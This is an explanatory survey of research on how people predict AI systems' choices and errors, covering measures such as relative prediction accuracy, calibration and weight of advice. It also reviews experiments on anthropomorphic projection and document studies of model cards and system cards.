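# Teaching Users What to Expect from AI Through Disclosure and Feedback

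## What it means to predict an AI system, and how studies measure it

People who use an artificial intelligence (AI) system form a mental model of how the system behaves, which they use to predict what it will do. They rely on these predictions to decide which tasks to hand over, which answers to accept and where to check the work. The predictions are often wrong. Developers and researchers try to correct them through disclosure (information about an AI's behaviour that users receive before or during use) and through feedback on individual decisions.

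Suppose a user lets an AI agent answer a charity appeal and spend up to 100 dollars. The user would have given 25 and expects the agent to give about 30, but it gives 50. The user misjudged how the agent divides money, though the agent has not malfunctioned and nobody can show that 30 was the correct sum. This mistake is common. In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment*, He, Shorrer and Xia (2025) asked people how many of 100 tokens OpenAI's GPT-4o would give to a stranger on a user's behalf. The average guess was 32, and the model gave 49.

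Such errors can do harm when people rely on them to decide whether to delegate. He and colleagues show this in a theoretical model where a person can take a default action, spend effort studying the case, or delegate to the AI with no effort. The loss is the squared distance between the action taken and the ideal one. Suppose the default brings an average loss of 1, one AI misses the ideal action by 2.1 and another by 1.9, and the person perceives only half of each miss. They expect a loss of 1.05², about 1.10, from the worse AI, so they do not delegate to it. They expect 0.95², about 0.90, from the better one, so they delegate whenever the effort of studying the case would outweigh that loss, and their true loss is 1.9², or 3.61. The better-aligned AI leaves this person worse off, which could not happen to someone with accurate beliefs. This result comes from the model; the experiment measured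 people's beliefs and did not let them delegate.

### What there is to predict

The donation has no answer that is right for everyone, and neither do decisions about how much risk to take or how long to wait for a larger payment. For such decisions, a user can only predict what the AI will choose, and the prediction can only be judged against the AI's actual choice.

When a question has a right answer, users can instead predict whether the AI will get it right. *It Takes Two to Tango* (Chandrasekaran, Yadav and colleagues, 2017) studied this with a program nicknamed Vicki that answered questions about photographs. In the "failure prediction" task, participants saw a photograph and a question and said whether Vicki would answer correctly. In the "knowledge prediction" task, they had to pick Vicki's exact answer from a vocabulary of 1,000. This is harder, because a person can know that a program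 is weak at some kind of question without knowing which wrong answer it will give. For example, Vicki had no mechanism for counting and often answered "2" to questions beginning "How many". When asked for the colour of the grass in a picture without grass, it tended to name a dominant colour in the image.

A user may also predict how the output changes when the input changes. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) describes a model that answers "yes" to "Can eagles fly?" and adds that all birds can fly. A reader will infer that the model also answers "yes" for penguins, even if the reader knows that penguins cannot fly. Such a prediction can be wrong even when the explanation is sound. For example, GPT-4 answered that a bacon sandwich would be hard to get in Casablanca because few people in a Muslim-majority country eat pork, but then answered "no" when asked whether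 pork belly was hard to find there.

### Disclosures and feedback

A model card is a short structured document in which a developer sets out a model's intended use, test results and limits. A system card does the same for a whole product or for the release of a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable models of its time. A label condenses some of this information into a few words or symbols, shown where people encounter the system. An accuracy statement gives a figure, such as 70% correct on a particular test. A behaviour description tells users in one sentence how an AI performs on a particular kind of case, for instance that it often misreads handwritten sevens. Examples show inputs beside the AI's outputs and leave users to find the pattern. Explanations give reasons for an output, either as text the model generates or by showing which parts of the input influenced the output most.

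Users get feedback after they have made a decision or a prediction. With outcome feedback, people learn the right answer after a decision, and so learn whether the AI was right. In *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI* (Ahn, Almaatouq and colleagues, 2021), participants estimated with an AI's help whether couples from a speed-dating event would want a second date, and some were shown after each estimate what the couple had done. With choice feedback, people predict what the AI will choose and then learn what it chose. The charity donor gets choice feedback on seeing the 50 dollars, but could not get outcome feedback because there is no right amount to donate.

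Even when a right answer exists, a person can learn what a system did without learning whether it was correct. Someone who guesses how a program will translate a sentence into Finnish and then reads the translation gets choice feedback immediately, but cannot tell whether the translation is correct without knowing Finnish. Chandrasekaran and colleagues gave participants something close to choice feedback by training them on Vicki's actual behaviour, and 50 examples were enough to improve predictions of both its failures and its answers.

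### Scoring the predictions

When the output is a quantity, the plainest measure is prediction error, the distance between what a person predicted and what the AI did. He and colleagues paid participants a bonus for each prediction within 10% of GPT-4o's average choice, which gives people a reason to think about the model and not just fill in a number. They also wanted to know in which direction the errors ran. Anthropomorphic projection is expecting an AI's choices to be closer to the average person's than they are, and they measure it by relative prediction accuracy:

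$$\text{RPA} = 1 - \frac{|\bar P - \bar Y|}{|\bar P - \bar Y| + |\bar P - \bar X|}$$

where $\bar P$ is the average prediction, $\bar Y$ the AI's average choice and $\bar X$ the average choice people make for themselves. If people give 20, the AI gives 60 and people predict 30, the prediction lies 30 from the AI and 10 from the people, so RPA is 1 − 30/40, or 0.25. A value of 1 means that the average prediction hits the AI's choice, and 0 that people predicted their own average.

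RPA uses the average prediction, so it can hide individual errors. If half the participants predict that the AI will give 10 tokens, the other half predict 90, and the AI gives 50, RPA is a perfect 1 although everyone is off by 40. He and colleagues therefore also test for self-projection, the expectation that an AI's choices will resemble one's own, by regressing each participant's prediction on that participant's own choice. A slope of 0.4 means that someone who gives 10 tokens more than another person expects the AI to give 4 more, although both are predicting the same AI.

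When a model's output is an answer or a category, studies usually measure simulatability, which is how accurately people can predict that output. Hase and Bansal (2020) distinguish two tests of simulatability in *Evaluating Explainable AI*. In forward simulation, a participant gets a new input and predicts the model's output. In counterfactual simulation, the participant sees an input and the model's output for it, then predicts the output for an altered version of that input.

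Both tests can reward people who know nothing about the model. One of Hase and Bansal's classifiers sorted film reviews into positive and negative and was right about 81% of the time. A participant who judged every review correctly without considering the classifier would therefore have predicted its output about 81% of the time. To prevent this, Hase and Bansal used equal numbers of items that the model got right and wrong, which reduces this strategy's accuracy to 50%. In the counterfactual test, they chose alterations that left the output unchanged half the time, so always predicting the original output would also be right only half the time. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, instead show participants a "robot's" answer to one question and tell them to predict its answer to a follow-up, regardless of their own beliefs. This instruction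 is a weaker safeguard than balancing the items, since participants with no other clue may still give the answer they think is correct. The score is accuracy with the model's explanation minus accuracy without it.

Studies also differ in whether participants may decline to make a prediction. Chen and colleagues score only the follow-up questions for which an explanation lets a reader infer an answer, and call the share of correct inferences precision. An explanation that covers very little can have high precision, so they also report how varied the covered questions are. Hase and Bansal require participants to predict every item, so their scores are not comparable with precision, even when both appear as percentages.

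### Calibration and discrimination

Predictions of whether an AI will be correct often take the form of probabilities, and these can be good in two separate ways. Calibration is agreement between how often a person expects the AI to be right and how often it is. Discrimination is the ability to tell the cases it will get right from those it will get wrong. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, measure both. For calibration they sort $N$ judgements into $M$ bins by stated confidence and average the gaps between confidence and accuracy, which gives the expected calibration error:

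$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,|\text{conf}(B_m) - \text{acc}(B_m)|$$

Here $B_m$ is the set of judgements in bin $m$, and a value of zero is perfect. To measure discrimination, they pair every correct answer of the AI with every incorrect one and calculate the share of pairs in which the person had more confidence in the correct answer. This share is called the area under the curve (AUC), and it is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect sorting.

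A blanket warning can improve calibration without improving discrimination. Suppose an AI gets 70% of questions right, and a user who can't tell which ones feels 95% sure of half its answers and 85% sure of the rest. The calibration error is 0.20. If a notice that the AI makes more mistakes than people think leads the user to lower every judgement by 20 percentage points, confidence falls to 75% and 65%, and the error drops to 0.05. AUC does not change, because subtracting the same amount from every judgement keeps the answers in the same order. The user has a better idea of how often the AI is right overall, but is no better at choosing which answers to check.

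People start out weak at discrimination. Steyvers and colleagues showed participants answers with explanations from GPT-3.5, PaLM2 and GPT-4o and asked how likely each answer was to be correct. Participants' AUC was between 0.59 and 0.60, compared with 0.75 to 0.78 for the models' internal probabilities for their answers. Participants were also overconfident on the multiple-choice questions. However, the researchers had picked questions to cover all levels of model confidence, and the models were right on only 50% to 55% of the multiple-choice questions, so someone whose expectations fitted everyday use could look overconfident.

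### Reliance, trust and team accuracy

Many studies never ask for a prediction and record what people do with the AI's output. Overreliance is accepting that output, or delegating, where it is not warranted. For numerical estimates the standard measure is weight of advice, the share of the distance from a person's first estimate to the AI's estimate that the person moves after seeing the AI's:

$$\text{WoA} = \frac{\text{final estimate} - \text{first estimate}}{\text{AI's estimate} - \text{first estimate}}$$

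A participant who puts the chance of a second date at 40%, sees the AI's estimate of 80% and moves to 60% has a weight of advice of 0.5. A weight of 0 means the person didn't move, and 1 means they fully adopted the AI's estimate. A negative weight means they moved away from the AI's estimate, and a weight above 1 means they moved past it. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) interprets the weight in terms of perceived precision. If a person averages the two estimates according to how precise they think each is, a weight of $w$ implies that they consider the AI $w/(1-w)$ times as precise as themselves. At a weight of 0.75, they treat the AI as three times as precise. The weight becomes erratic when the two initial estimates are close together. With a first estimate of 40%, an AI estimate of 42% and a final answer of 45%, the weight is 2.5. Ahn and colleagues discard cases where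 the gap is under 15 percentage points. Weight of advice also doesn't measure whether the AI was right, so a person who fully adopts a wrong estimate scores 1.

Trust ratings are an even less direct measure of prediction than reliance is. They record an attitude, usually by asking how much people agree with a set of statements, whereas reliance is behaviour. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, point out that people may trust a system highly because it agrees with them, or distrust a system but have to use it anyway. Ratings of helpfulness can also be a poor measure of prediction. Hase and Bansal's participants rated explanations from 1 to 7 on whether they showed why the system had decided as it did. For film reviews, these ratings had no detectable relation to how often participants predicted correctly. A rating of 5 rather than 4 was associated with a change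 in correct predictions of somewhere between −2.9 and +5.2 percentage points.

Team accuracy, how often a person working with an AI reaches the right answer, may rise only slightly when the person learns to predict the AI perfectly, even though it seems to be the measure that matters most in practice. Suppose an AI answers 70 of 100 four-option questions correctly, and a user learns exactly which 30 it will miss. The user knows nothing about the subject, so they guess on those 30 without consulting the AI and get an average of 7.5 right. Expected team accuracy rises from 70% to 77.5%. An expert who knew the same 30 questions were coming and could answer them all alone would raise it to 100%.

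Team accuracy can also rise sharply when users haven't learned to tell the AI's right answers from its wrong ones. A second user distrusts the same AI, rejects half its answers at random and guesses instead, for an expected score of 35 + 12.5, or 47.5. If a statement of the AI's accuracy persuades this user to accept every answer, the score rises to 70. That gain is three times what the first user got from knowing exactly when the AI fails. For reasons like this, Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, propose scoring whether users can anticipate failures, instead of measuring team accuracy as earlier work did.

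In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) still measure team performance, but they divide the shortfall into two losses. They compute the best score possible with the information available, then the best score possible for someone who follows the AI as often as the real participant did. The gap between those two scores is the loss from relying on the AI too much or too little overall. The gap between the second score and the participant's actual score is the discrimination loss, which comes from following the AI in the wrong cases. For the distrustful user, the best possible score is 77.5. Someone who also rejected half the answers, but chose well which ones to reject, would score 62.5. The user actually scored 47.5, so they lost 15 points to too little reliance and 15 to poor discrimination. However, a user who accepts every answer shows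 no discrimination loss, whether or not they could have predicted the AI's errors, because they never choose which answers to reject.

### What each kind of study can show

In document analysis, researchers read model cards or labels and record what developers disclose and what they leave out. This method cannot show whether anyone read the document or predicted the model better afterwards. Surveys record what people say they noticed, understood or trust. A survey measures only opinion unless researchers also ask people to predict the AI's behaviour and check their answers against what it does.

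A randomised experiment assigns people to conditions by chance, so if the groups differ by more than chance would produce, the difference comes from the intervention. Ahn and colleagues randomly assigned 1,511 participants to six combinations of explanation and feedback. Their results are narrow, though, because they come from one task, with ten scored couples per person. Participants in such experiments are also seldom experts. Of the 22 experiments on reliance that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 recruited novices. An experiment also can't show whether an effect would carry over to another task or model unless it includes one.

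Before-and-after studies test the same people twice, so differences between individuals don't distort the comparison and a small sample can be enough. Stringham and colleagues tested 20 people before and after teaching them where a model fails. Without a comparison group that takes both tests but gets no teaching, part of any gain may come from practice. Hase and Bansal's forward test has a milder form of this problem. Participants saw the explanations while looking at the same 16 examples a second time, and the second look could have helped by itself.

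Field data, such as logs of how often staff accept or override a system's suggestions, come from real work with real stakes and can cover months. But they rarely include what users expected the AI to do, so if overrides fall after a company publishes a label, users may know the system better or may have stopped checking its suggestions.

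## Experiments on what people wrongly expect AI to do

People tend to predict what an AI system will do based on how humans behave. They expect its choices to be similar to those of humans, and often to their own. They also expect it to struggle with whatever humans find difficult. Correcting these expectations requires knowing how the errors vary across users, because a single figure can correct an error that everyone makes in the same direction but not one that differs from user to user.

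### Predicting choices that have no right answer

In January 2025, He and colleagues gave 300 US residents nine problems, including the donation game in which people guessed 32 and GPT-4o gave 49. Participants first made choices for themselves, playing for tokens worth a tenth of a cent each. They then learned that a chatbot had faced the same problems on behalf of a human user, read the exact instructions it had received, and predicted its average answer. Each accurate prediction earned 10 cents. Participants got no feedback until the experiment ended. He and colleagues released their paper in February 2025 and revised it in April 2026.

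Two of the problems were bets, one was about waiting for a larger payment, four were about sharing tokens with a stranger, and two were games of strategy. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players do better if both cooperate than if both defect, but each gains by defecting, whatever the other does. In the guessing game, the player whose number is closest to two-thirds of the average guess wins.

He and colleagues describe each person's prediction with two parameters:

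$$P_i = \bar X + r\,(\bar Y - \bar X) + \rho\,(X_i - \bar X)$$

Here $X_i$ is person $i$'s choice, $\bar X$ is the average human choice, and $\bar Y$ is the AI's average choice. The last term averages to zero across the group, so the average prediction equals the average human choice plus $r$ times the AI's deviation from it. At $r = 1$ people account for the whole deviation, and at $r = 0$ they ignore it. The slope $\rho$ measures self-projection.

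In the donation game, people gave an average of 27 tokens out of 100 and predicted that the AI would give 32, but it gave 49. They expected the AI to deviate from people by 5 tokens, and it deviated by 22. The ratio of expected to actual deviation, $r$, is therefore 5/22, or about 0.23. With unrounded averages, it is 0.20.

| Problem | People's own choice | Their prediction | GPT-4o's choice | $r$ | $\rho$ |
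|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bet from 100 tokens, 35% chance of tripling the stake | 32 | 36 | 12 | 0.15 | 0.37 |
| Bet from 200 tokens, 50% chance of 2.5 times the stake | 92 | 97 | 123 | 0.16 | 0.44 |
| Tokens in 60 days worth as much as 150 in 30 days | 300 | 282 | 175 | 0.15 | 0.46 |
| Gift from 100 tokens | 27 | 32 | 49 | 0.20 | 0.35 |
| Gift from 300 tokens | 80 | 90 | 143 | 0.16 | 0.44 |
| Gift from 100 tokens, stranger gets double | 29 | 33 | 64 | 0.11 | 0.49 |
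| Gift from 100 tokens, stranger gets half | 28 | 30 | 39 | 0.17 | 0.38 |
| Prisoner's dilemma, % cooperating | 57 | 51 | 10 | 0.13 | 0.15 |
| Guessing game, 0 to 100 | 51 | 49 | 24 | 0.08 | 0.40 |

In every problem, the 95% confidence interval for $r$ lay below 0.5, the point at which the average prediction is as close to the AI's choice as to people's own. For the 100-token bet, even the low figure in the table overstates how well people predicted the chatbot's bet. People expected the chatbot to stake more than they themselves did, but it staked far less. He and colleagues estimate $r$ by relative prediction accuracy, which uses absolute distances and cannot fall below zero. Solving the equation above for $r$ instead gives about −0.22.

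A developer could correct the shared error by publishing the same figures on the AI's behavior for every reader. Each problem would need its own figure, because GPT-4o's deviations follow no simple rule. GPT-4o gave a stranger about half its tokens but cooperated only 10% of the time in the prisoner's dilemma. It staked less than people did on the bet that barely paid on average, and more than they did on the better bet. A card describing the model as generous or cautious would probably have improved some predictions and worsened others.

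Self-projection is harder to correct because it shifts users' predictions in different directions. With the donation game's $\rho$ of 0.35, the equation implies that someone who keeps everything predicts a gift of about 22 tokens, and someone who gives away half predicts about 40. If a notice tells both that the chatbot gives 17 tokens more than people expect, and both add 17 to their guess, they predict 39 and 57. The chatbot actually gives 49, so one is 10 too low and the other 8 too high, even though the average error across all users has disappeared. Giving users the exact figure would correct both predictions in this game, but they would still have to extrapolate to decisions that no card lists.

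People do project themselves onto the AI when they extrapolate. Participants also predicted how the chatbot would share 200 tokens, a problem they had not faced themselves, so they were not just repeating or adjusting an earlier answer. For each extra token they had given from 100, they expected the chatbot to give 0.85 tokens more from 200. Their choices in the sharing problems explained 10% to 18% of the variation in these predictions, while their bets explained at most 4%, which fits the idea that people attribute their own generosity to the AI.

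The two errors are also distinct. If people took a weighted average of their own choice and the AI's true choice, $r$ and $\rho$ would add up to 1, but the sums were between 0.28 and 0.60.

A published figure would also have to name the model. He and colleagues tested three other models of the time on the same problems. In the donation game, GPT-4o-mini gave 31 tokens, Gemini 1.5 Pro gave 89 and Gemini 1.5 Flash gave none. People's average guess of 32 was almost exactly right for GPT-4o-mini but far off for the two Gemini models. Choices can also change with each new release. The estimate of $\rho$, by contrast, depends only on people's predictions and their own choices, so it is the same whichever model supplies the answers. He and colleagues therefore expect self-projection to outlast the errors about any particular model.

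In September 2025 they repeated the experiment with 300 new participants, who predicted the average choices of other people. Self-projection was about as strong as it had been for AI. The slopes ranged from 0.22 to 0.59, and the slope for AI was on average 0.87 times the slope for humans. However, the average predictions were much more accurate. Participants gave 20 tokens in the donation game and predicted 24, and 55% cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma, compared with a predicted 56%. The two groups differed in age and generosity, so small differences between the experiments mean little. Still, self-projection appears to be a general habit that people bring to AI, so psychologists' attempts to remove it between people are relevant here.

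### Why projection leads to too much delegation

Both errors make an AI look closer to the user's wishes than it is. In He and colleagues' theoretical model, where a person can delegate, study the case at some cost or take a default action, this produces too much delegation. Let $b$ be the distance between the AI's choice and what the average person would want, and $\theta$ the distance between what this user wants and what the average person wants. If the AI's deviations do not lean in one direction overall, delegating costs the user $b^2 + \theta^2$ on average, but the user expects to lose only

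$$r^2 b^2 + (1-\rho)^2\,\theta^2$$

With the donation game's values of 0.20 and 0.35, the user would count 4% of the loss from the AI's deviation and 42% of the loss from being unlike the average person.

This is also why a better-aligned AI can leave a biased user worse off. Suppose $r$ is 0.20 and the default action brings a loss of 1. A user who wants exactly what the average person wants becomes willing to delegate once the AI's miss falls below 5, but delegating is better than the default only when the miss is below 1.

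Even a partial correction helps in this model. If a disclosure raised $r$ from 0.20 to 0.50, the user would be willing to delegate at a miss of 2 instead of 5, and would delegate wrongly less often.

Self-projection can hurt people with moderately unusual preferences more than people with very unusual ones. Suppose that the AI does exactly what the average person wants, that $\rho$ is 0.4, and that the default again brings a loss of 1. A user whose wishes lie 1.6 from the average expects to lose (0.6 × 1.6)², or 0.92, by delegating, and delegates whenever studying the case would bring a larger loss. The true loss from delegating is 2.56. A user who lies 1.7 from the average expects a loss of 1.04, so chooses the default over delegating and never loses more than 1. A developer cannot tell which of these users is reading a card, so a warning suited to the average reader would miss the people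 who most need it.

### Experience with AI

He and colleagues found no sign that people learn how an AI chooses simply by using it. They compared participants who used generative AI on at least two days a week with those who used it less. The baseline prediction error was about 34 points on a 100-point scale, and frequent users' error was 0.13 points lower, with a standard error of 1.33. People who had used GPT models or paid for a subscription also did not differ detectably from the rest. Frequent use was not reliably associated with less self-projection, and people who had tried text chatbots projected slightly more than those who had not.

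People who agreed that AI makes decisions similar to humans' had about 8% lower error. Software detected some participants copying text from the page, and their error was also lower, by about 15%. Some of them may have asked a chatbot for the answer.

These numbers make a large benefit from ordinary use unlikely, since the confidence interval for frequent users extends to an improvement of only about 3 points. But experience may still improve predictions. Participants chose how much to use AI, so frequent users may have started with worse predictions and caught up. Ordinary use also gives little practice at this task. Someone who uses a chatbot to draft emails rarely sees it divide money, and seldom predicts its answer before reading it. Participants also got no feedback on their predictions, so the study didn't test whether choice feedback would help.

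### What people think an AI should do

In *Do people expect different behavior from large language models*, Niszczota and Antoniou (2026) measured people's expectations of how fairly an AI should share, rather than their predictions of how fairly it will. They asked representative samples of 1,153 people in the UK and 1,505 in the US to rate how socially appropriate various decisions were. Some participants read about a human making the decision, and others about a language model acting on a human's behalf. Participants could earn a bonus by giving the most common rating, so their answers reflect what they thought the shared view was.

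The British sample rated the 11 possible ways of dividing £10 with someone who has no say in the split. They considered an equal split the most appropriate choice for both humans and language models. But they rated 8 of the 11 splits lower when a language model made them, including the equal split, which scored 0.20 lower on a scale from −1 to 1.

The American sample rated how appropriate decisions were in the ultimatum game, where one player proposes a split and the other can reject it, leaving both with nothing. Participants found it about as appropriate for a language model to reject an offer on someone's behalf as for a person to do so. They also rated rejecting a low offer the same whether a person or a language model had made it. But when the proposer offered more than half, they rated rejection as 0.12 to 0.17 points more appropriate if the offer came from a language model. Niszczota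 and Antoniou infer that people object to a machine giving away too much of its user's money. However, people may not act on these norms. In an earlier experiment with repeated play, which Niszczota and Antoniou cite, people were less likely to reject a generous offer from an AI than from a human.

The ratings help interpret the donation guesses, although they are not predictions and so contain no error for a disclosure to correct. GPT-4o's gift of 49 tokens is close to the equal split that British participants thought most appropriate, while He and colleagues' participants expected 32, near what people gave. The two experiments used different people and wording, but the comparison suggests that people predict an AI's behavior from how humans behave, not from how they think an AI should behave. Accurate predictions also need not lead to acceptance, since a user who learns that an assistant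 gives away half may object to that.

### Predicting where an AI will succeed

After seeing an AI answer a few questions correctly or incorrectly, users infer which other questions it will get right. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, call this inference the human generalization function. They asked participants how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, showed them its response to a different question, and let them revise the estimate. They collected 18,972 such judgements on questions from 79 tasks, including law, mathematics and logic puzzles.

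For most pairs of questions drawn at random, people did not revise their estimate. The revisions they did make followed a pattern. BERT, a small language model that the researchers trained on these judgements, predicted which pairs would prompt a revision with an AUC of 0.81, where 0.5 is guessing. Wrong answers prompted more revisions than right ones, with BERT's predicted chance of a revision averaging 46% after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one.

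Such inferences can make a more capable model less useful. Vafa and colleagues imagine one model that can only do arithmetic and another that can also do multivariable calculus, but not the simpler single-variable kind. The user sees that the first model is limited and gives it only arithmetic. The user concludes that the second is good at mathematics in general and gives it every kind of problem, including single-variable calculus, so it makes more errors than the first.

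To see whether this happens with real models, the researchers scored eight of them on how well people's beliefs matched the models' answers. The score depends on the stakes. A user with little to lose might rely on a model whenever success seems more than 50% likely, while a user with much to lose might require 99%. At the higher threshold, the score gives far more weight to confidence in wrong answers. GPT-4 had the highest score at the 50% threshold (0.569) and the lowest at 99% (0.379).

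Vafa and colleagues offer only thin evidence for their conclusion that larger models can induce false confidence. The top score at the 99% threshold was only 0.392, and it came from Alpaca, a much weaker model. The calculation used 500 sampled pairs of questions and BERT's estimates of what people would believe. All eight models are now old.

The finding that people generalise in predictable ways is more useful for designing a remedy. In one case, participants saw Llama-2 work out which position a footballer ended up in after a series of swaps, and became more confident that it would answer a nearly identical question correctly, but it got that question wrong. A developer who can predict such inferences could look for the wrong ones and warn users about them, instead of listing every weakness.

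### Projecting human difficulty onto AI

Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, offer an explanation for how people generalise: they judge an AI as they would judge a pupil. A pupil has a certain ability and each problem a certain difficulty, so failing an easy problem is stronger evidence of low ability than failing a hard one. This reasoning misleads when the AI finds different problems hard. In Dreyfuss and Raux's model, the difficulty that people perceive a task to have for the AI is

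$$\tilde\delta = \lambda\,\delta_{\text{human}} + (1-\lambda)\,\delta_{\text{AI}}$$

where $\lambda$ is the degree of projection. At $\lambda = 1$ people assume that the AI finds hard exactly what humans find hard.

They tested this on 414 multiple-choice problems from an international school mathematics test, and measured each problem's difficulty by the share of people who got it wrong. The August 2023 version of ChatGPT, based on GPT-3.5, answered 82% correctly and did about as well on problems people found hard as on those they found easy. The researchers paid 911 participants for accurate estimates of ChatGPT's chance of solving particular problems, and another 222 for estimates of a random person's chance.

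On average, participants gave ChatGPT an 80% chance of solving a problem correctly, close to its actual accuracy of 82%. But they gave it about 90% on the easiest problems and 65% on the hardest. Telling them its overall accuracy would therefore have taught them little. They needed to learn that ChatGPT failed as often on easy problems as on hard ones, so a simple sum needed checking as much as a difficult one.

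Participants then saw ChatGPT's answer to one more problem and revised their estimate for a hard one. Dreyfuss and Raux estimate that a success on a hard problem raised confidence by about 13 percentage points more than a success on an easy one, while a failure on an easy problem lowered it by about 5 points more than a failure on a hard one. Teaching users with examples therefore carries a risk, because one striking blunder can make them doubt the AI on problems it would solve.

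Seeing many results does not necessarily correct this. Someone who projects fully and sees an AI beat humans at one kind of task will conclude that it is more capable and must also beat them at the other kind. In the model, such a person will therefore use the AI for everything or for nothing, even when splitting the work would be best.

In an experiment on this prediction, humans solved 78% of the easy problems and 23% of the hard ones, while the AI solved 66% of both. Participants assigned 60 problems, one at a time, to a human or the AI, and learned after each whether the chosen solver had succeeded. They then decided who should solve ten more problems of each kind. Giving the easy ones to humans and the hard ones to the AI yields an average of 14.4 correct answers out of 20, compared with 13.2 for giving them all to the AI.

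Dreyfuss and Raux also varied how they presented the AI. One group saw "Morgan", which had a human-like logo and answers that appeared as if someone were typing them. The other saw a "black box", which the instructions described without reference to humans. After 60 rounds of feedback, 34% of the 59 people in the Morgan group gave the AI everything, compared with 15% of the 58 in the black-box group. In the Morgan group, 55% made the best choice, compared with 73% in the black-box group.

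The drop in full adoption is better supported than the rise in best choices. It also appeared in an earlier sample of 309 people, and in the later sample it held after the researchers adjusted for the lower expectations that the black box created from the start. The earlier sample showed no rise in best choices. Dreyfuss and Raux attributed this to participants misjudging which problems humans found easy, and told the later sample which problems were at grade-school level and which were at high-school level. The evidence that a less human presentation leads to better decisions therefore comes from 117 people who had that extra help.

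People also forgive an AI more readily for mistakes that a human might make. Dreyfuss and Raux studied this with Dewey, a chatbot on the parenting website ParentData that matches each question to a stock of answers checked by humans. When it fails, it gives a good answer to a different question. If a parent asks which brand of car seat to buy, advice on where to install the seat and advice on baby food brands are both useless, but only the second is baffling.

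The researchers recruited 905 current or expecting parents online and showed each five real chatbot conversations, three with useful answers and two with useless ones. Half the parents saw understandable errors and half saw baffling ones. Other parents had rated the two kinds of error as equally useless. Parents' estimates of the chatbot's accuracy fell 80% further after the baffling errors than after the understandable ones, and their trust fell 75% further. Given a choice between a link to the chatbot and a link to parenting articles, 39% of the parents who had seen baffling errors chose the chatbot, compared with 49% of those who had seen understandable ones. Within three weeks, 1.3% of the first group (about 6 people) had used it, compared with 3.3% of the second (about 15).

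The argument that these parents overreacted rests on how Dewey works. It shows the stored answer with the highest matching score, and it measures similarity differently from a human. Confusing car seats with baby food is therefore much weaker evidence of a poor system than of a poor human adviser. A parent who doesn't know this has good reason to leave. A sentence telling parents that the chatbot sometimes picks the wrong stored answer, and that the mistake can look odd, would address the mistaken inference directly. Dreyfuss and Raux varied only the errors that parents saw, so their experiment does not show whether such a sentence would have kept more parents using Dewey.

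## Model cards, labels and warnings: document studies, interviews and surveys

A sentence explaining how Dewey picks its answers could have helped only the parents who saw it. The established places for such explanations are model cards, product labels, and short warnings beside a chatbot's answers. Researchers have examined what developers write there and what readers think of it. They have mostly measured how easy a format is to read, how much people trust the AI, and how willing they are to use it. All three can increase without people's predictions about the AI becoming more accurate.

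### From model cards to statements of intent

Mitchell and colleagues proposed the model card in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019). On a card, developers describe a model's intended uses, the uses they advise against, the training and test data, the test results, and any ethical concerns. Mitchell and colleagues wanted results for separate groups as well as overall. One of their sample cards, for a program that detects smiles in photographs, gives separate error rates for women and men and for younger and older people. Readers can use these rates to form an expectation about a particular photograph.

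A model card that tells users what to expect is harder to write for a chatbot than for a smile detector. A smile detector has one task, so a short table can cover most of what its users need to predict, but people ask chatbots for almost anything. Google reports on its *Model Cards* website that it has adapted its recent cards as generative AI has advanced.

Developers of frontier models publish system cards, which also report tests for dangerous abilities and for unwanted behaviour such as deception. In *System Card: Claude Opus 5.5* (September 2026), for example, Anthropic treats the model as having reached the lower of its two risk thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, the one for known types of weapon. Regulators need this information, but it will not help an accountant predict whether the model will misread an invoice.

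Some developers also publish descriptions of how they intend their models to behave, such as OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for Claude. Under the Model Spec, OpenAI's rules override the instructions of a company that builds a product on the model, and the company's instructions override the user's. Someone who knows this can predict that a shop's chatbot will avoid a topic the shop has ruled out, even if a customer insists.

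However, a statement of intent describes a model's actual behaviour only to the extent that training worked. It also leaves many choices open. If the user has not specified an amount, an assistant that faithfully follows instructions could give a stranger either 30 or 49 of 100 tokens. To test whether such a document improves predictions, researchers could give it to half of a group, ask everyone to predict what the model will do in new cases, and compare the predictions with what it does.

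### What developers write in model cards

*What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) studied the model cards on Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. In October 2022 the site hosted 74,970 models. The 32,111 (43%) that had a card accounted for 90.5% of downloads. The study used software to search each card for keywords that indicate particular sections.

| Section | All cards | Cards of the 100 most downloaded models |
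|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |
| Citation | 14.4% | 67% |
| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9% |

Developers were much more likely to describe how they made a model than how well it worked or where it failed. The share of model cards with a limitations or evaluation section was also falling.

Even a limitations section may not help a reader predict failures. Only 27.2% of these sections, or about 1 in 20 of all cards, discussed limitations of the model itself. Some were useful, such as one developer's warning that a summary might leave out information from the end of a text longer than 1,024 tokens (words or parts of words). From this, a reader can predict that the model might miss the conclusion of a long report. Other developers wrote only that the training data might contain biases, which doesn't help a reader work out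 which outputs to distrust. Among the 100 most downloaded models, 89.2% of the limitations sections contained a disclaimer, for instance that the model was not intended for production. Such disclaimers discourage people from relying on a model without explaining what would go wrong if they did.

The evaluation sections tended to give one overall result per test instead of the separate results Mitchell and colleagues wanted. An overall result can hide poor performance on a group of cases.

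These counts date from just before ChatGPT's release and cover 6,392 accounts of all kinds, so they do not describe what the largest AI companies publish today. A keyword search also cannot show whether the information on a card is correct.

Liang and colleagues then tested whether a better card affects how much people use a model. They chose 42 popular models that had no card or one of at most 100 words. One of the researchers, who worked at Hugging Face, wrote a detailed card of about 600 words for each model, which took about 40 minutes per card. The researchers compared weekly downloads in the three weeks before and after the new cards were added, and did the same for 92 similar models that got no new card.

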